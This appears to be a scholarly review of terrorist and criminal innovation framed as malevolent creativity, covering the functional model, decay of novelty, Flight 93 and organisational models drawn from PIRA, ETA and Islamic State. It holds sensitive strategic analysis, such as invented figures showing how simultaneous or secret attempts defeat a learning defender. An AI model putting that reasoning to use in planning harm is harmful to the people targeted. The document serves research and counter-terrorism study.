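# Terrorist and Criminal Innovation as Creativity

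## What it means to call an attack or a fraud creative

Terrorist and criminal innovation means devising and using new methods of attack, theft or deception. The standard examples from terrorism are the airliner hijackings that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) began in 1968 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the plainest examples from crime are frauds. Political scientists have written about terrorist innovation since the 1980s. Psychologists of creativity took up the subject later, mostly after a 2008 paper in which David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley proposed a functional model, a theory that judges harmful products by the same criteria as useful ones. Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025) report in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* that the database Scopus listed 182 papers on "dark creativity"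 by July 2025.

### Novel and effective

Most researchers start from what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, the production of something both novel and effective. "Effective" means that the thing serves a purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists "useful", "worthwhile" and "fit" as alternatives to the word. Both conditions are necessary. A meaningless string of letters may be new but does nothing, while a mass-produced kitchen knife, an example from Pearson's *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* (2020), does its job but is not new. The definition applies first to products, which include ideas and plans as well as objects, and people count as creative because of what they produce.

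Some scholars define creativity differently. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), argued for a third criterion modeled on American patent law, which requires an invention to be non-obvious as well as new and useful. The two-part definition remains the usual one. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the article devoted to it is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*.

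The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Livingston (2018), in *Explicating 'creativity'*, illustrates the difference with the high jump. Richard Fosbury won Olympic gold in 1968 with a backward jump he had devised. Debbie Brill, a Canadian, independently worked out a similar jump about two years after him, so she was creative too, though not first. Valeriy Brumel set six world records with the familiar straddle technique, but Livingston denies that this was creative, because Brumel did a known thing better than anyone else. By the same reasoning, a bomb or a theft is not creative just because it is bigger than earlier ones.

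The novelty of an attack or fraud can also be judged against what its defenders expected. These are the police, intelligence services, regulators, auditors or intended victims who try to stop it. Kfir (2020), in *Between Creativity, Innovation and Terrorism Studies Part I*, describes a creative terrorist act as one that the security services had not considered, or had dismissed as too outlandish or too costly to guard against. An act can be new by one of these measures and old by another. Hijackers without political aims had seized aircraft in Latin America before 1968, so the PFLP's first hijacking was not new in history, but it was new to the PFLP and to the conflict with Israel. A swindler who copies a foreign scheme that local banks have never heard of will surprise them without having had a new idea.

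Research on harmful creativity judges effectiveness by the attacker's purpose, and by that measure the September 11 attacks were effective. But attackers often have several purposes. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) reports a workshop at which experts disagreed about whether the PFLP's hijackings had worked. Some called them a failure because they had not liberated Palestine, while others called them a success because they had met the more immediate goal of putting the Palestinian cause before the world. Whether the hijackings meet the standard definition of creativity therefore depends on which goal the researcher uses, and if the researcher doesn't state it, effectiveness is left undefined.

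The definition also excludes most crime. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley describe a Canadian teenager who wanted to see a film, so he stole a new television from a parked truck and sold it in a nearby bar for $20, the price of a ticket and some popcorn. The police found him that evening. Cropley and Cropley contrast such impulsive theft with crimes in which the offender works out a new technique to take more or avoid arrest, which they find most readily in fraud. The definition separates creative crime less clearly from lawful conduct, because creative compliance (arranging affairs to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose) may break no law.

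### Can something harmful be creative?

Philosophers disagree about whether a harmful thing can meet the definition of creativity. Their dispute is about "value", the word many of them use where psychologists say "effective". One side measures value by the maker's goals. Livingston holds that an act is creative if it is an original and effective means to its end, whether that end is good, bad or indifferent, and the functional model uses the same standard. The other side holds that "creative" implies approval, like "progress", which people do not apply to a change they think bad. David Novitz therefore refused to call malicious acts creative and proposed "ingenious destructiveness" instead. Livingston replies that we can say without contradiction that a sadist has created a new instrument of torture. Berys Gaut raises a harder problem for the goal-based view. If someone had foiled the September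 11 plot, it would have served none of its makers' purposes, yet the idea would have been just as inventive. Gaut therefore requires only that a thing be good of its kind, so a plan can be good as a terrorist plan even if nobody carries it out. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition altogether, arguing that a novel torture device may be creative even if it kills too quickly to do what its maker wanted. Pearson argues that calling an attack creative still involves some approval, because people who do so feel some wonder at its originality even while they judge it an evil overall.

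"Creative" here means that a method was new and served its maker's purpose. It does not imply praise. Gaut's foiled plot is still hard to fit to this definition. Livingston's answer to creative failures is that some part of them worked, as when an early flying machine got off the ground but crashed because it couldn't be steered. No part of a plot has worked if the police break it up in the planning stage, so calling it creative means estimating that it would have worked, and that estimate may be wrong.

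### Having the idea and carrying it out

Malevolent creativity is creativity intended to harm others. (Psychologists use the term "negative creativity" when the harm comes from carelessness.) Malevolent innovation is carrying out a harmful creative idea. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe a sequence in which a person frames a problem, generates ideas, judges them and forecasts their outcomes, sometimes seeks other people's support, selects one idea and finally acts on it. They cite estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of creative ideas are never carried out. That range is for creative ideas in general, and the rate for terrorist or criminal plans could be higher or lower.

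Their own data also suggest this. In one study, 107 people thought up original acts of revenge on someone who had wronged them in an imagined scene, then said whether they would carry out these ideas in real life. Only 18.7 per cent said yes, and those who said no had scored higher for malevolent creativity than those who said yes. A yes-or-no answer about an imagined situation is weak evidence of how people would act, but it does not support the assumption that the most inventive people are the most dangerous.

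Scholars of terrorism use "innovation" mainly for what groups have actually done, and they commonly divide it into three types, which Rasmussen and Hafez define by what changes:

- *Tactical innovation* brings new means to old goals. The Basque separatist group ETA had killed only with firearms until 1973, when it used explosives to assassinate the Spanish prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, as part of a campaign already five years old.
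- *Strategic innovation* sets new goals that call for new means. The PFLP turned from striking at Israel directly to winning the attention of the world.
- *Organisational innovation* changes how a group is structured or how it recruits. Al-Qaeda, which could no longer easily send its own militants abroad after 2001, recruited and trained "homegrown" attackers for London.

One campaign can involve every type of innovation. The PFLP's hijackings served a new goal, exploited weak airline security and used German and Japanese recruits. *Counterterrorism and Terrorist Innovation* (Kfir, 2020) notes that Martha Crenshaw, the political scientist who distinguished the types, conceded that strategic and tactical innovation can be hard to tell apart. *Navigating Terrorist Innovation* (Lubrano, 2023) proposes a different scheme with an "operational" category. The goal of fraud is nearly always money,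 so most new frauds would count as tactical.

### Recombination and Boden's three kinds

Recombination means making something new by joining elements that already exist, and it counts fully as creativity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes idea generation in general as searching memory and then recombining what is found. Boden calls joining old ideas in new ways *combinational* creativity. The simplest examples are imaginary animals, such as a horse with wings.

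Her other two kinds depend on a conceptual space, which is a set of elements and the rules for combining them, such as the rules of chess or English grammar. *Exploratory* creativity means finding something new that the rules already allow. Dickens did this when he put six adjectives before "old sinner" to describe Scrooge, since grammar sets no limit on their number. *Transformational* creativity means changing a rule to make something possible that wasn't before. Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key.

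Most terrorist innovation recombines earlier methods. The experts whom Rasmussen and Hafez convened agreed that innovation is often a gradual synthesis of earlier innovations. The September 11 attacks combined hijacking with suicide bombing. ETA's assassins dug a tunnel under a Madrid street, an idea they took partly from ten ETA members' escape from prison by tunnel. Adam Dolnik concludes in *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) that terrorists mostly copy and adapt, and that the technologies they use are never completely new.

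Boden's kinds of creativity are harder to apply to attacks than to music, because they describe how a mind reached an idea, and the public record mostly shows only the result. The September 11 attacks are combinational in their parts but look transformational to anyone who had taken it as a rule that hijackers want to land and bargain. Crenshaw, in a paper appended to the workshop report, suggests that attackers reason by analogy from a familiar situation to a new one, but adds that this is hard to trace.

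### An opponent who wants the product to fail

Pearson's example of beneficial creativity is Brunel's Clifton Suspension Bridge. Unlike an attack or a fraud, the bridge did not have to work against people looking for ways to defeat it. In Livingston's closer example, a chess player may invent an opening that nobody has tried, but it is not effective if any moderately skilled opponent can beat it. Whether an attack or a fraud works likewise depends on what the defender knows and does, so inspecting the attack or fraud alone cannot settle the question.

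A method becomes less effective once defenders know of it and can prepare, which creativity researchers call the decay of novelty. Attackers then adapt. Crenshaw cites research by Donatella della Porta on violent groups in Germany and Italy, where both sides kept changing tactics in response to each other. Counter-measures can also shift attacks from one kind to another. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings apparently declined while kidnappings and assassinations rose. The workshop experts thought that terrorists innovate mostly to solve problems of this sort, and seldom for the sake of novelty. Dolnik partly agreed, but pointed to groups whose leaders wanted spectacular methods to express rage or symbolize their aims.

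### Kinds of evidence

Case studies give the fullest account of how a method came about, but they also suffer most from hindsight. The workshop's experts thought that police or intelligence work could have given warning in five of their seven cases, but what the signs meant became clear only afterwards. Luck also distorts case studies. ETA's plot began when someone told the group about Carrero Blanco's daily visits to church, and a chance tip like that teaches little about the next plot. Researchers also pick famous attacks. The workshop called for more research on innovations that failed or that no other group took up, because without it nobody can say how they differ from the successes.

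Records of many attacks or crimes avoid the bias of selecting only famous cases, but they have the least data on the most harmful events. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the prediction of catastrophic terrorism and described the historical record as sparse or non-existent. Fraud records also leave out frauds that nobody detected.

Experiments let researchers vary one condition at a time, but their weakness is that participants only imagine the harm. They may produce vicious ideas because they were told to, or because they enjoy entertaining a taboo thought in safety. Scores on such tests correlate only weakly with self-reported behaviour (between 0.14 and 0.36 in the studies that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues cite), and the most common questionnaire does not separate having harmful ideas from acting on them.

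Forecasts by analysts and red teams (people assigned to think or act as the adversary to find weaknesses) are hard to score because a good warning may prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. Tests of AI systems raise the question of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with such a system than without it. A test that ends with a written plan measures a judge's opinion of the plan and doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out against a defender.

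## A theory of harmful novelty in competition with a defender

Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley took the criteria for their 2008 functional model from earlier work on engineering, where a new design has to meet a need. The model grades harmful products and describes how they lose their effect once an opponent has seen them.

### Four criteria, in order

Cropley (2010), in *Malevolent Innovation*, names four criteria for a functionally creative product:

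- *Relevance and effectiveness*: the product meets the need for which its maker made it.
- *Novelty*: the product is new.
- *Elegance*: the product is neat and well worked out, with nothing wasted.
- *Generalisability*: the product, or the idea behind it, also solves other problems.

The order matters because each criterion counts only if the product meets the ones before it. Suppose an employee steals by sending the firm false invoices. An old trick that works is effective but routine. A new trick that works is creative, more so if it needs few forged papers and no accomplices, and even more so if it would work at other firms. A product that is new but doesn't work is not on the scale, and Pearson quotes the 2008 paper's term for it, "merely aesthetic".

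Attack records give the criteria some support. *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* reports that three dimensions of innovation emerged from a sample of attacks: novelty, relevance and elegance. Generalisability did not emerge, perhaps because the record of a single attack cannot show whether the method would work elsewhere. Elegance is hard to judge fairly because anyone who knows that a plan succeeded is likely to find it neat, and might have called the same plan reckless if it had failed.

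### Competing solutions

The 2008 paper sums up its key ideas in eleven principles meant to help design counter-measures. The most basic idea is that malevolent creativity works the same way as benevolent creativity and differs only in its purpose. Researchers can therefore study an attack through its product, as they would study an invention, without first explaining the attacker's personality.

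Cropley and Cropley put most weight on the idea of competing solutions. A checkpoint helps the defender keep weapons out of a building, but it creates a problem for the attacker. Any way around it that the attacker finds becomes the defender's next problem. Both sides are making products, so the four criteria apply to counter-measures as much as to attacks, and the defender needs creativity too. Cropley and Cropley cite a US counter-terrorism committee that in 2002 called, in effect, for more divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to one question.

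Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, compares such contests to the arms races between predators and prey. The classic criminal example is the safe. Manufacturers added manganese steel, copper layers that carry heat away and, later, internet-connected alarms, while thieves took up new cutting tools. A method that worked for either side could later stop working.

Not every offender competes with a defender in this way. Ekblom notes that casual criminals rarely move from an easy opportunity to one that is harder, riskier and less rewarding, so a modest obstacle may stop them. Terrorist groups, by contrast, may persist for years or even generations. The idea of competing solutions fits them and professional fraudsters better than it fits the boy who stole a television to pay for a film.

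### How novelty decays

Cropley writes that every creative product, once in use, "sows the seeds of its own destruction". In an attack this happens in steps.

The theory starts with surprise, which gives the attacker an advantage. Hari (2010), in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Counterterrorism*, argues that terrorist acts must surprise their targets, who would otherwise take steps to prevent or avoid them. Defenders may also be slow to take an unfamiliar danger seriously. The Conversation's *Human nature can steer people away from new things* calls this tendency an originality bias and treats it as a blind spot in law enforcement and homeland security.

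Using the method then reveals it. A terrorist can hardly avoid this, because an attack must be noticed to frighten people. A fraudster often can, since the victims of a successful fraud may not know for years that they have lost anything. In fraud, the decay therefore begins when someone discovers the method, which may be long after its first use.

Next, the defender adapts. It has to understand what happened, find a countermeasure and put it in place, and it may fail or run out of money at any point. Knowing about the attacks is not enough. Hijackings were public from the start, yet they apparently declined only once airports had metal detectors.

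Finally, the attacker has to find something new. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, likens this search to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American military strategist John Boyd. Attackers keep looking for ways round security measures, and some turn to the internet. Ekblom calls successful discoveries "breakouts with transient advantage" and gives the tank in the First World War as an example. In Ekblom's account, how soon a security measure becomes obsolete depends on the kind of offender, their resources and the pace of social and technical change. Ekblom also thinks faster technical change is reducing how long a new defence stays effective.

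Cropley's statement covers every product and service, so it is too broad if it means that they all stop working. A manufacturer loses an advantage when rivals copy its product, but the product works as well as before. Knowledge of a method makes it ineffective only where somebody wants it to fail and can counter it.

### United Flight 93

The best-known example of this decay happened in one morning. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and a third into the Pentagon. Passengers on a fourth, United Airlines Flight 93, called people on the ground and learned of the earlier crashes. They fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board.

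Cropley argues that the novelty that made the earlier attacks so successful had decayed by the fourth hijacking. Until that day, passengers had reason to think that hijackers wanted to land and bargain, so sitting still was safest. News from the ground removed that reason. Cropley describes the passengers' response as possibly quite creative, and as partly successful if, as is usually assumed, the hijackers meant to hit the White House or the Capitol.

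The argument is persuasive, but it rests on one flight, which differed from the others in more than what its passengers knew. For instance, it carried four hijackers, while each of the other planes carried five. The Pentagon crash also counts against any simple version of the theory in which public knowledge alone makes a method fail. The method still worked there more than half an hour after the second crash in New York, when television audiences around the world already knew what the hijackers were doing. On Flight 93, the news seems to have mattered because it reached people who were able to act on it while there was still time.

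### Simultaneity and secrecy: an invented illustration

To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that a method succeeds with probability 0.9 while the defender does not know of it and 0.1 afterward, and that an attacker makes four attempts. If all four happen at the same moment, the defender cannot learn between them, and the expected number of successes is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If they come one after another and the defender learns from the first, the expected number is 0.9 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.2. The method and the number of attempts are the same in both cases, so the difference of 2.4 is due entirely to the defender's learning.

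The defender may not learn so quickly. The expected number of successes then rises by 0.8 for each further attempt that the attacker makes before the defender knows of the method:

| When the defender learns of the method | Expected successes in four attempts |
|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 0.4 |
| After the first | 1.2 |
| After the second | 2.0 |
| After the third | 2.8 |
| Not before the fourth is over | 3.6 |

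Simultaneity and secrecy can therefore substitute for each other. An attacker whose method becomes obvious on first use has a reason to make all the attempts at once. A fraudster whose victims notice nothing can spread the four attempts over several years and still expect 3.6 successes.

But a simultaneous plan puts every attempt at risk together. It usually involves more people, any of whom may talk, and if the defender learns of the method beforehand, the expected number of successes drops from 3.6 to 0.4. Simultaneity also helps much less when the attacker needs only one success, because it mainly raises the expected number of successes. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the probability of at least one success is 0.9999 for four simultaneous attempts and about 0.93 for four in sequence with the defender learning after the first.

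In the example, the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at once. This is an important simplification, because real defenders usually learn gradually, and sooner in some places than in others.

### Two routes for the defender

The model suggests that a defender can make novelty decay faster, so that the attacker gets fewer attempts before the defender adapts, and can also prepare competing solutions in advance, so that even an unknown method is less likely to work. In the invented example, a defender who learns after the first attempt instead of the third cuts the expected number of successes from 2.8 to 1.2. Faster learning does nothing against four simultaneous attempts, because all four are over before the defender can adapt. Only preparation helps in that case. If it lowered the success rate of an unknown method from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected number of successes would fall from 3.6 to 2.0.

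Making novelty decay faster means noticing a new method early and telling whoever can act on it. Cropley and Cropley describe how police in Boston set up a number for text messages because witnesses were afraid to be seen talking to them. The police then turned an ice-cream truck into a patrol vehicle, from which officers gave children free ice cream and reminded them of the number. Cropley and Cropley say that useful tips "soared", but give no figures. They offer the story as an example of novelty in policing, but it also illustrates a cheap way for police to learn of crimes sooner. The Conversation recommends that security organisations discuss each novel threat they have missed and then correct the weakness.

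Spreading news of a method quickly has a drawback, because the news also reaches people who might copy it. Ekblom mentions software kits that let amateurs produce working computer viruses, so that one person's invention equips many others. A public warning is most useful when the people who receive it can act at once, as the passengers on Flight 93 could. When the remedy will take years, a warning may help imitators more than defenders.

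Preparing competing solutions requires some idea of what is coming, which is one reason organisations use red teams. Such preparation can also waste money, and Cropley and Cropley cite James and Taylor's warning about counter-measures that guard against the wrong threat. Ekblom finds the comparison with evolution useful but says it gives "no clear ability to predict in detail" what terrorists will do next.

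If nobody can predict the next method, it makes sense to prepare generalisable defences, meaning ones that work against many methods. Cropley and Cropley take an example from auditing, where Wilks and Zimbelman proposed that auditors vary the timing and type of their checks and make some of them random. Such checks can catch a scheme that the auditor has never imagined, because the fraudster cannot arrange the books around them. They should also lose effectiveness slowly, since knowing that checks are random does not reveal when the next one will come.

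Cropley and Cropley also describe a more striking but less convincing idea, an "auto-immune" airliner in which non-lethal dart pistols would drop from the panels above the seats during a hijacking so that the passengers could outgun the hijackers. The idea is novel, and they are careful not to endorse it. But the hijackers would be sitting under the same panels and could take pistols too. The device would also counter only one kind of attack, which passengers had already begun to resist without it.

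### Prediction or redescription?

A theory that can describe any outcome once it has happened explains very little. The functional model runs this risk in two ways.

The first problem is circularity. The 2008 paper argued that terrorists exploit creativity to achieve their goals, but its definition of a creative product includes effectiveness, so creative attacks work by definition. Researchers should test whether novel attacks work better than familiar ones, which requires rating each attack's novelty without knowing its outcome.

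The idea of decay is just as easy to apply after the event. The theorist can say that a successful attack's novelty was intact and that a failed attack's novelty had decayed. If the passengers on Flight 93 had stayed in their seats, the theorist could have said that they had not yet absorbed the news. The theorist can explain the Pentagon crash in the same way, by saying that the world already knew the method but the people whose knowledge mattered did not. That may well be right, but it is a prediction only if the theorist decides beforehand whose knowledge counts and how much time they need.

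Stated that carefully, the model makes testable predictions. A method's success rate should fall after defenders learn of it, and fall sooner where they share information quickly. The model also predicts that attackers will bunch their attempts when a method depends on surprise and is exposed by use, spread them out when the method stays hidden, and change methods more often where defenders adapt quickly. It does not predict what the new methods will be. It is also uncertain how reliably pressure produces novelty, because an attacker who loses a familiar method may do worse instead of finding a new one.

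### Crude attacks that work

The model works less well for an attack that is effective but crude, such as a shooting with an ordinary rifle in an unguarded place. Such an attack is a routine product under the four criteria, because it meets the attacker's need without being new. That classification is correct, but it may mislead a reader who takes the scale of creativity for a scale of danger, since a routine attack can kill more people than an ingenious one.

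Such an attack also conflicts with Hari's claim that terrorist acts must surprise their targets, unless "surprise" covers both an unexpected method and an unexpected time and place, which Ekblom distinguishes. Defenders know that someone may attack with a rifle and are uncertain only about when and where, whereas few had thought of flying a passenger plane into a tall building. A method stops being surprising once people hear about it, but they remain uncertain about time and place because they can learn little from one shooting about where the next will be.

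A crude method has nearly the same chance of success before and after the defender knows of it. If the two probabilities in the invented example were 0.6 and 0.5, four simultaneous attempts would yield 2.4 expected successes and four in sequence would yield 2.1. The attacker would gain little by keeping the method secret or making the attempts simultaneously, and the defender would gain little by spreading the news faster. Guards, barriers and ordinary police work would help the defender more because they lower both probabilities.

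Cropley and Cropley would probably reply that they never meant to explain such attacks. Their book is about "resourceful" rather than impulsive crime. This is a fair limit, but it leaves a gap. A patient attacker may plan carefully and still choose a familiar method because it has worked before. Such an attacker is neither impulsive nor inventive, and so doesn't obviously fit either category.

They could answer the objection about prediction by saying that the model exists to help people choose counter-measures. They complain, following the criminologists Wolfe and Piquero, that administrators without a theory do not know why their successful measures work. This defence gives up the claim to forecast attacks, but it makes a different, testable claim that defenders who use the model choose better measures than equally experienced defenders who do not.

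## Models of the creative process applied to terrorist organisations

The functional model evaluates a finished attack or fraud but does not explain how a group arrives at one. To explain that, researchers turned to industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, which divides creative work into stages and studies what helps or hinders each. Gill, Horgan, Hunter and Cushenbery applied these ideas to terrorism in *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations* (2013). Earlier researchers had modelled how terrorist groups copy one another, while Gill and colleagues examined what prompts creativity and innovation in a terrorist organisation and which traits make an organisation more prone to them.

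Workplace research may apply to terrorist groups because they do much of what other organisations do. According to *Violent Innovation* (2017), a handbook chapter, they must keep finding new and covert ways to recruit members, raise money and plan attacks. Volders (2016), in *Assessing the Terrorist Threat*, writes that they also divide labour, discipline members and keep accounts.

### The stages in a clandestine group

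Versions of the stage model differ, but most include finding a problem, gathering information, generating ideas, evaluating them and implementing one. An example is how the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, came to make its own mortars. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes this process.

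Defenders often create the problem that a clandestine group tries to solve, whereas a firm may find its problem in a customer's complaint or a rival's product. Kfir, drawing on Gill and Brian Jenkins, writes that the process may begin when a group asks whether an existing tactic still satisfies it. PIRA's usual weapons, for example, had become less useful against bases and police stations after the security forces strengthened them.

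The group then needs information, and RAND distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. *Explicit* knowledge exists in a physical form, such as a document or a device, and passes easily between people. *Tacit* knowledge is the skill and judgment that people acquire through practice and mostly pass on face to face. PIRA reportedly found explicit knowledge in military reference books. Tacit knowledge is harder for a secret group to obtain because the group cannot openly advertise for experts. Even willing teachers may not have the right skills. For example, Iran and Syria trained the Lebanese group Hizballah to use one weapon as a regular army would, which did not suit small units, so Hizballah had to develop its own methods.

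Kfir contrasts open brainstorming, where a group collects even outlandish ideas without judging them, with "idea synthesis", where it defines the problem closely and looks for a few good answers. Nobody knows how often terrorist groups use either method. Gill, Braddock and colleagues concede in *Islamic State Propaganda as a Precedent* that researchers know very little about how Islamic State came up with its ideas. Researchers can study a group's publications more easily than its hidden discussions.

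Evaluation means judging whether an idea would work and what the group might lose by trying it. Kfir suggests that this stage may explain why terrorist groups prefer tried methods, since they are weaker than the state and a failed new method could do them enormous harm. Groups also evaluate what they have done, as PIRA and the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah did in reviews after operations. Groups can draw the wrong lessons from these reviews, because it is often unclear which change produced a good or bad result, especially when several units are changing their methods at once.

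Implementation took PIRA years, and the group repeatedly had to return to the earlier stages of the creative process. Its early mortars went astray and killed civilians, and some killed the members using them. The group studied the faults, changed the design and tried again. Late in its campaign, it attacked the prime minister's residence in Downing Street with mortars.

Lubrano's doctoral thesis, *The slow route to victory*, proposes a similar sequence for changes of strategy. Lubrano compares PIRA, ETA and Italy's Red Brigades and derives four stages: evaluation, formulation, adoption and implementation. Evaluation comes first here, presumably because the group is judging its existing strategy. Lubrano finds that strategic innovation builds up gradually and does not necessarily lead to more violence.

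These stages are a useful checklist, but they explain less than they seem to. People must have an idea before they can carry it out, so almost any successful innovation fits the sequence in retrospect. The model would be more informative if it predicted the stage at which most ideas fail. To test that, researchers would need records of rejected ideas, which clandestine groups have good reason not to keep.

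### What prompts innovation, and what helps it

Gill, Cushenbery and three colleagues list the drivers of innovation at length in the later chapter on Islamic State's propaganda. They argue that innovation usually has several causes at once, which lie in individuals, teams, leaders, the organisation and its surroundings.

Many of the prompts to innovate come from outside the group. Effective counter-terrorism may force a group to experiment, and rival groups may try to outbid one another for the support of the same community. A group may also need something new because its audience has tired of the old. Gill and colleagues quote Lakomy, who observed in 2017 that Islamic State's releases had lost the uniqueness that was striking in 2014 and 2015.

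But pressure can also make a group less able to innovate. As Islamic State came under heavier attack, Lakomy noticed previously rare editing mistakes in its major videos, and Milton recorded a severe drop in output during 2016.

Gill and colleagues give expertise more weight than any other individual trait. They cite research showing that people need to know a field well to solve its problems creatively, even though newcomers may seem freer of old habits. Some researchers estimate that most people take ten years to make an important contribution. Islamic State's media staff, for example, included people who had worked for news channels and technology companies. Inventive people can be difficult colleagues. Their readiness to break social norms helps them have ideas but also makes conflict more likely, and they tend to withdraw from company. A good team offsets this by pooling different kinds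 of expertise and giving feedback, and a cohesive team makes decisions more efficiently.

Leaders help most when they have technical expertise, because they can then judge what their followers can do. They also provide money, encouragement and freedom to work. Defectors told the journalists Miller and Mekhennet that senior media staff in Islamic State ranked equally with their military counterparts.

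An organisation's structure can help or hinder its creativity. Employees in one study mostly thought that rules hindered their creativity, yet with too little structure nobody evaluates ideas or sees them through. Large organisations have more money and staff, but they also have more established arrangements that a new method would disturb. An organisation's surroundings also affect its creativity. Islamic State, for example, held territory where its staff could work in relative safety, and it used social media that others had created.

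Most of these findings come from ordinary workplaces, and Islamic State fits them imperfectly. Workplace research favours flexible organisations over bureaucratic ones, but Islamic State was strictly hierarchical. Gill and colleagues suggest that its media department was spread over so many physical and virtual sites that it may have worked as a set of competing teams, and they mention similar competition among PIRA's bomb-makers. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it for a case that otherwise counts against the theory.

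### Lubrano, Dass and RAND

Other frameworks differ partly because scholars define innovation differently, which may also explain why they disagree about how inventive terrorists are. For Lubrano, adaptation, emulation and improvisation are only "gateways" to innovation. A group innovates when it goes on to break up and reformulate substantial parts of how it operates. Adam Dolnik's wider definition, in *Terrorist Innovation*, includes any new method or technology and any improvement to an existing capability. A group that buys a few drones to film its propaganda has innovated by Dolnik's definition but probably not by Lubrano's.

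Lubrano classifies innovations as tactical, operational or strategic. The middle category comes from military thought, where the operational level links individual engagements to the overall strategy.

Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, uses the same three levels to sort the causes of innovation. Dass wrote the model for the research network GNET and calls causes inside the group "intrinsic factors":

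- *Strategic*: the group's goals, leaders and ideology.
- *Operational*: its technical capabilities.
- *Tactical*: its access to equipment and materials, which depends on money and territory.

Three "extrinsic enablers" come from outside the group: technological developments around the world, knowledge transfer and adversity. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important and illustrates it with the spread of drones. Islamic State set up a specialised unit and recruited people with scientific training, and other groups then copied its methods. Help has even passed between groups with opposed ideologies, such as Yemen's Ansar Allah (the Houthis) and the local branch of al-Qaeda. Dass also writes that "adversity breeds innovation", but this omits the harm adversity can do to a group's capacity.

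RAND studied organisational learning, a broader subject than creativity. In its model, a group acquires knowledge, interprets it, distributes it to members who can use it and stores it, not necessarily in that order. The stage models leave out storage, which matters a great deal to a group that may lose its experts to arrest or death. RAND also names eight characteristics of a group that affect its learning: command structure, communications, capacity to absorb new knowledge, stability of membership, operating environment, connections to sources of knowledge, spending on learning, and culture.

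PIRA's South Armagh unit, one of its most stable, illustrates the value of keeping the same members. They worked together for many years, made fewer mistakes than members elsewhere and often introduced new weapons and tactics. But learning is not always creative, because it also includes getting better at an old method, such as shooting more accurately.

### Secrecy and the exchange of ideas

New ideas often come from people who know different things and talk to one another. Clandestine groups restrict such talk by dividing members into compartments, so that one arrest does not expose everyone. This is part of a wider problem that the political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls "the terrorist's dilemma". As Volders explains it, leaders need to communicate with members to control the violence, but the defender could discover any message or meeting. Without enough control, members may choose the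 wrong target or kill so many people that the cause loses support. The Real IRA's 1998 bombing in Omagh killed 29 people and caused such outrage that the group lost much of its support.

Dividing a group into compartments limits how its members can combine what they know. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has twelve members and that a new idea requires knowledge from two of them. If everyone can talk to everyone else, there are 66 possible pairs. If the group splits into four isolated cells of three, only 12 pairs remain, but an arrested member can identify only two others instead of eleven.

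Patrizio Peci, a leader of the Red Brigades, wrote that members of a small group discussed everything, including the mistakes that had led to arrests. In a large, compartmentalised group, he wrote, general discussion became almost impossible and "everyone ends up doing more or less what he wants".

Groups look for ways to learn despite the limits secrecy imposes. According to RAND, PIRA never completed its move to separate cells, because members still had to pass on skills in person. PIRA and Hizballah also grouped specialists in units where they could learn from each other without informing everyone else. Territory beyond the defender's reach helps even more, since members can meet and experiment there. Among RAND's cases, groups with such havens seemed to learn markedly better than those without.

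Compartments still allow some kinds of creativity. PIRA's cells had enough autonomy to try different things, and the group could repeat whatever worked. Isolation may increase the number of independent experiments, but it also makes recombination less likely because it separates people whose knowledge might fit together. The group loses most when a cell cannot pass on a useful discovery.

### Does central leadership help or hinder?

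In *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, Moghadam argues that the literature treats innovation as the work of leaders and overlooks middle managers and other subordinates. Scholars credit Shoko Asahara, for example, with pushing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to develop nerve gas, and Wadie Haddad with the PFLP's turn to hijacking. Some inventive people are not members of the group. Moghadam finds that the September 11 plot required both initiative from below and direction from above.

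Other researchers put more emphasis on loose organisation. Kfir argues that it encourages innovation because members need nobody's approval to act, but also describes the newer jihadist networks' attempts at technological creativity as crude and limited. *The adaptive dynamics that make terrorist teams tick*, from the Smith School of Business, reports research by Spitzmuller and Park in which leadership that emerges within a team is key to its success. They mention that the Madrid train bombers funded their attack through petty crime, without central planning. This is good evidence of adaptability but weaker evidence of creativity, since petty crime is an old way to raise money.

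By contrast, Dass describes how Islamic State ran its drone programme through a central bureaucracy and how al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen adopted drones under the direction of its leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi.

The disagreement about leaders shrinks when tactics and strategy are considered separately. RAND concludes that autonomy favours tactical experiments, while central command favours strategic learning, because somebody has to compare results across the group and change its course. Some PIRA units sabotaged their leaders' negotiations by carrying out attacks during the talks. Hizballah, which had tighter command, was better able to learn strategically. *Choosing what (not) to do next* (Lubrano, 2024) similarly finds that various people take part in evaluating and formulating a new strategy, but that leaders are crucial in adopting and implementing it.

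Central leadership probably hinders a group that needs many ideas and helps one that has to choose an idea and fund it. This fits the cases, but the historical record may exaggerate the role of leaders, because a leader's decision to adopt a method leaves more evidence than a subordinate's suggestion that nobody took up.

### How far a terrorist group resembles a firm

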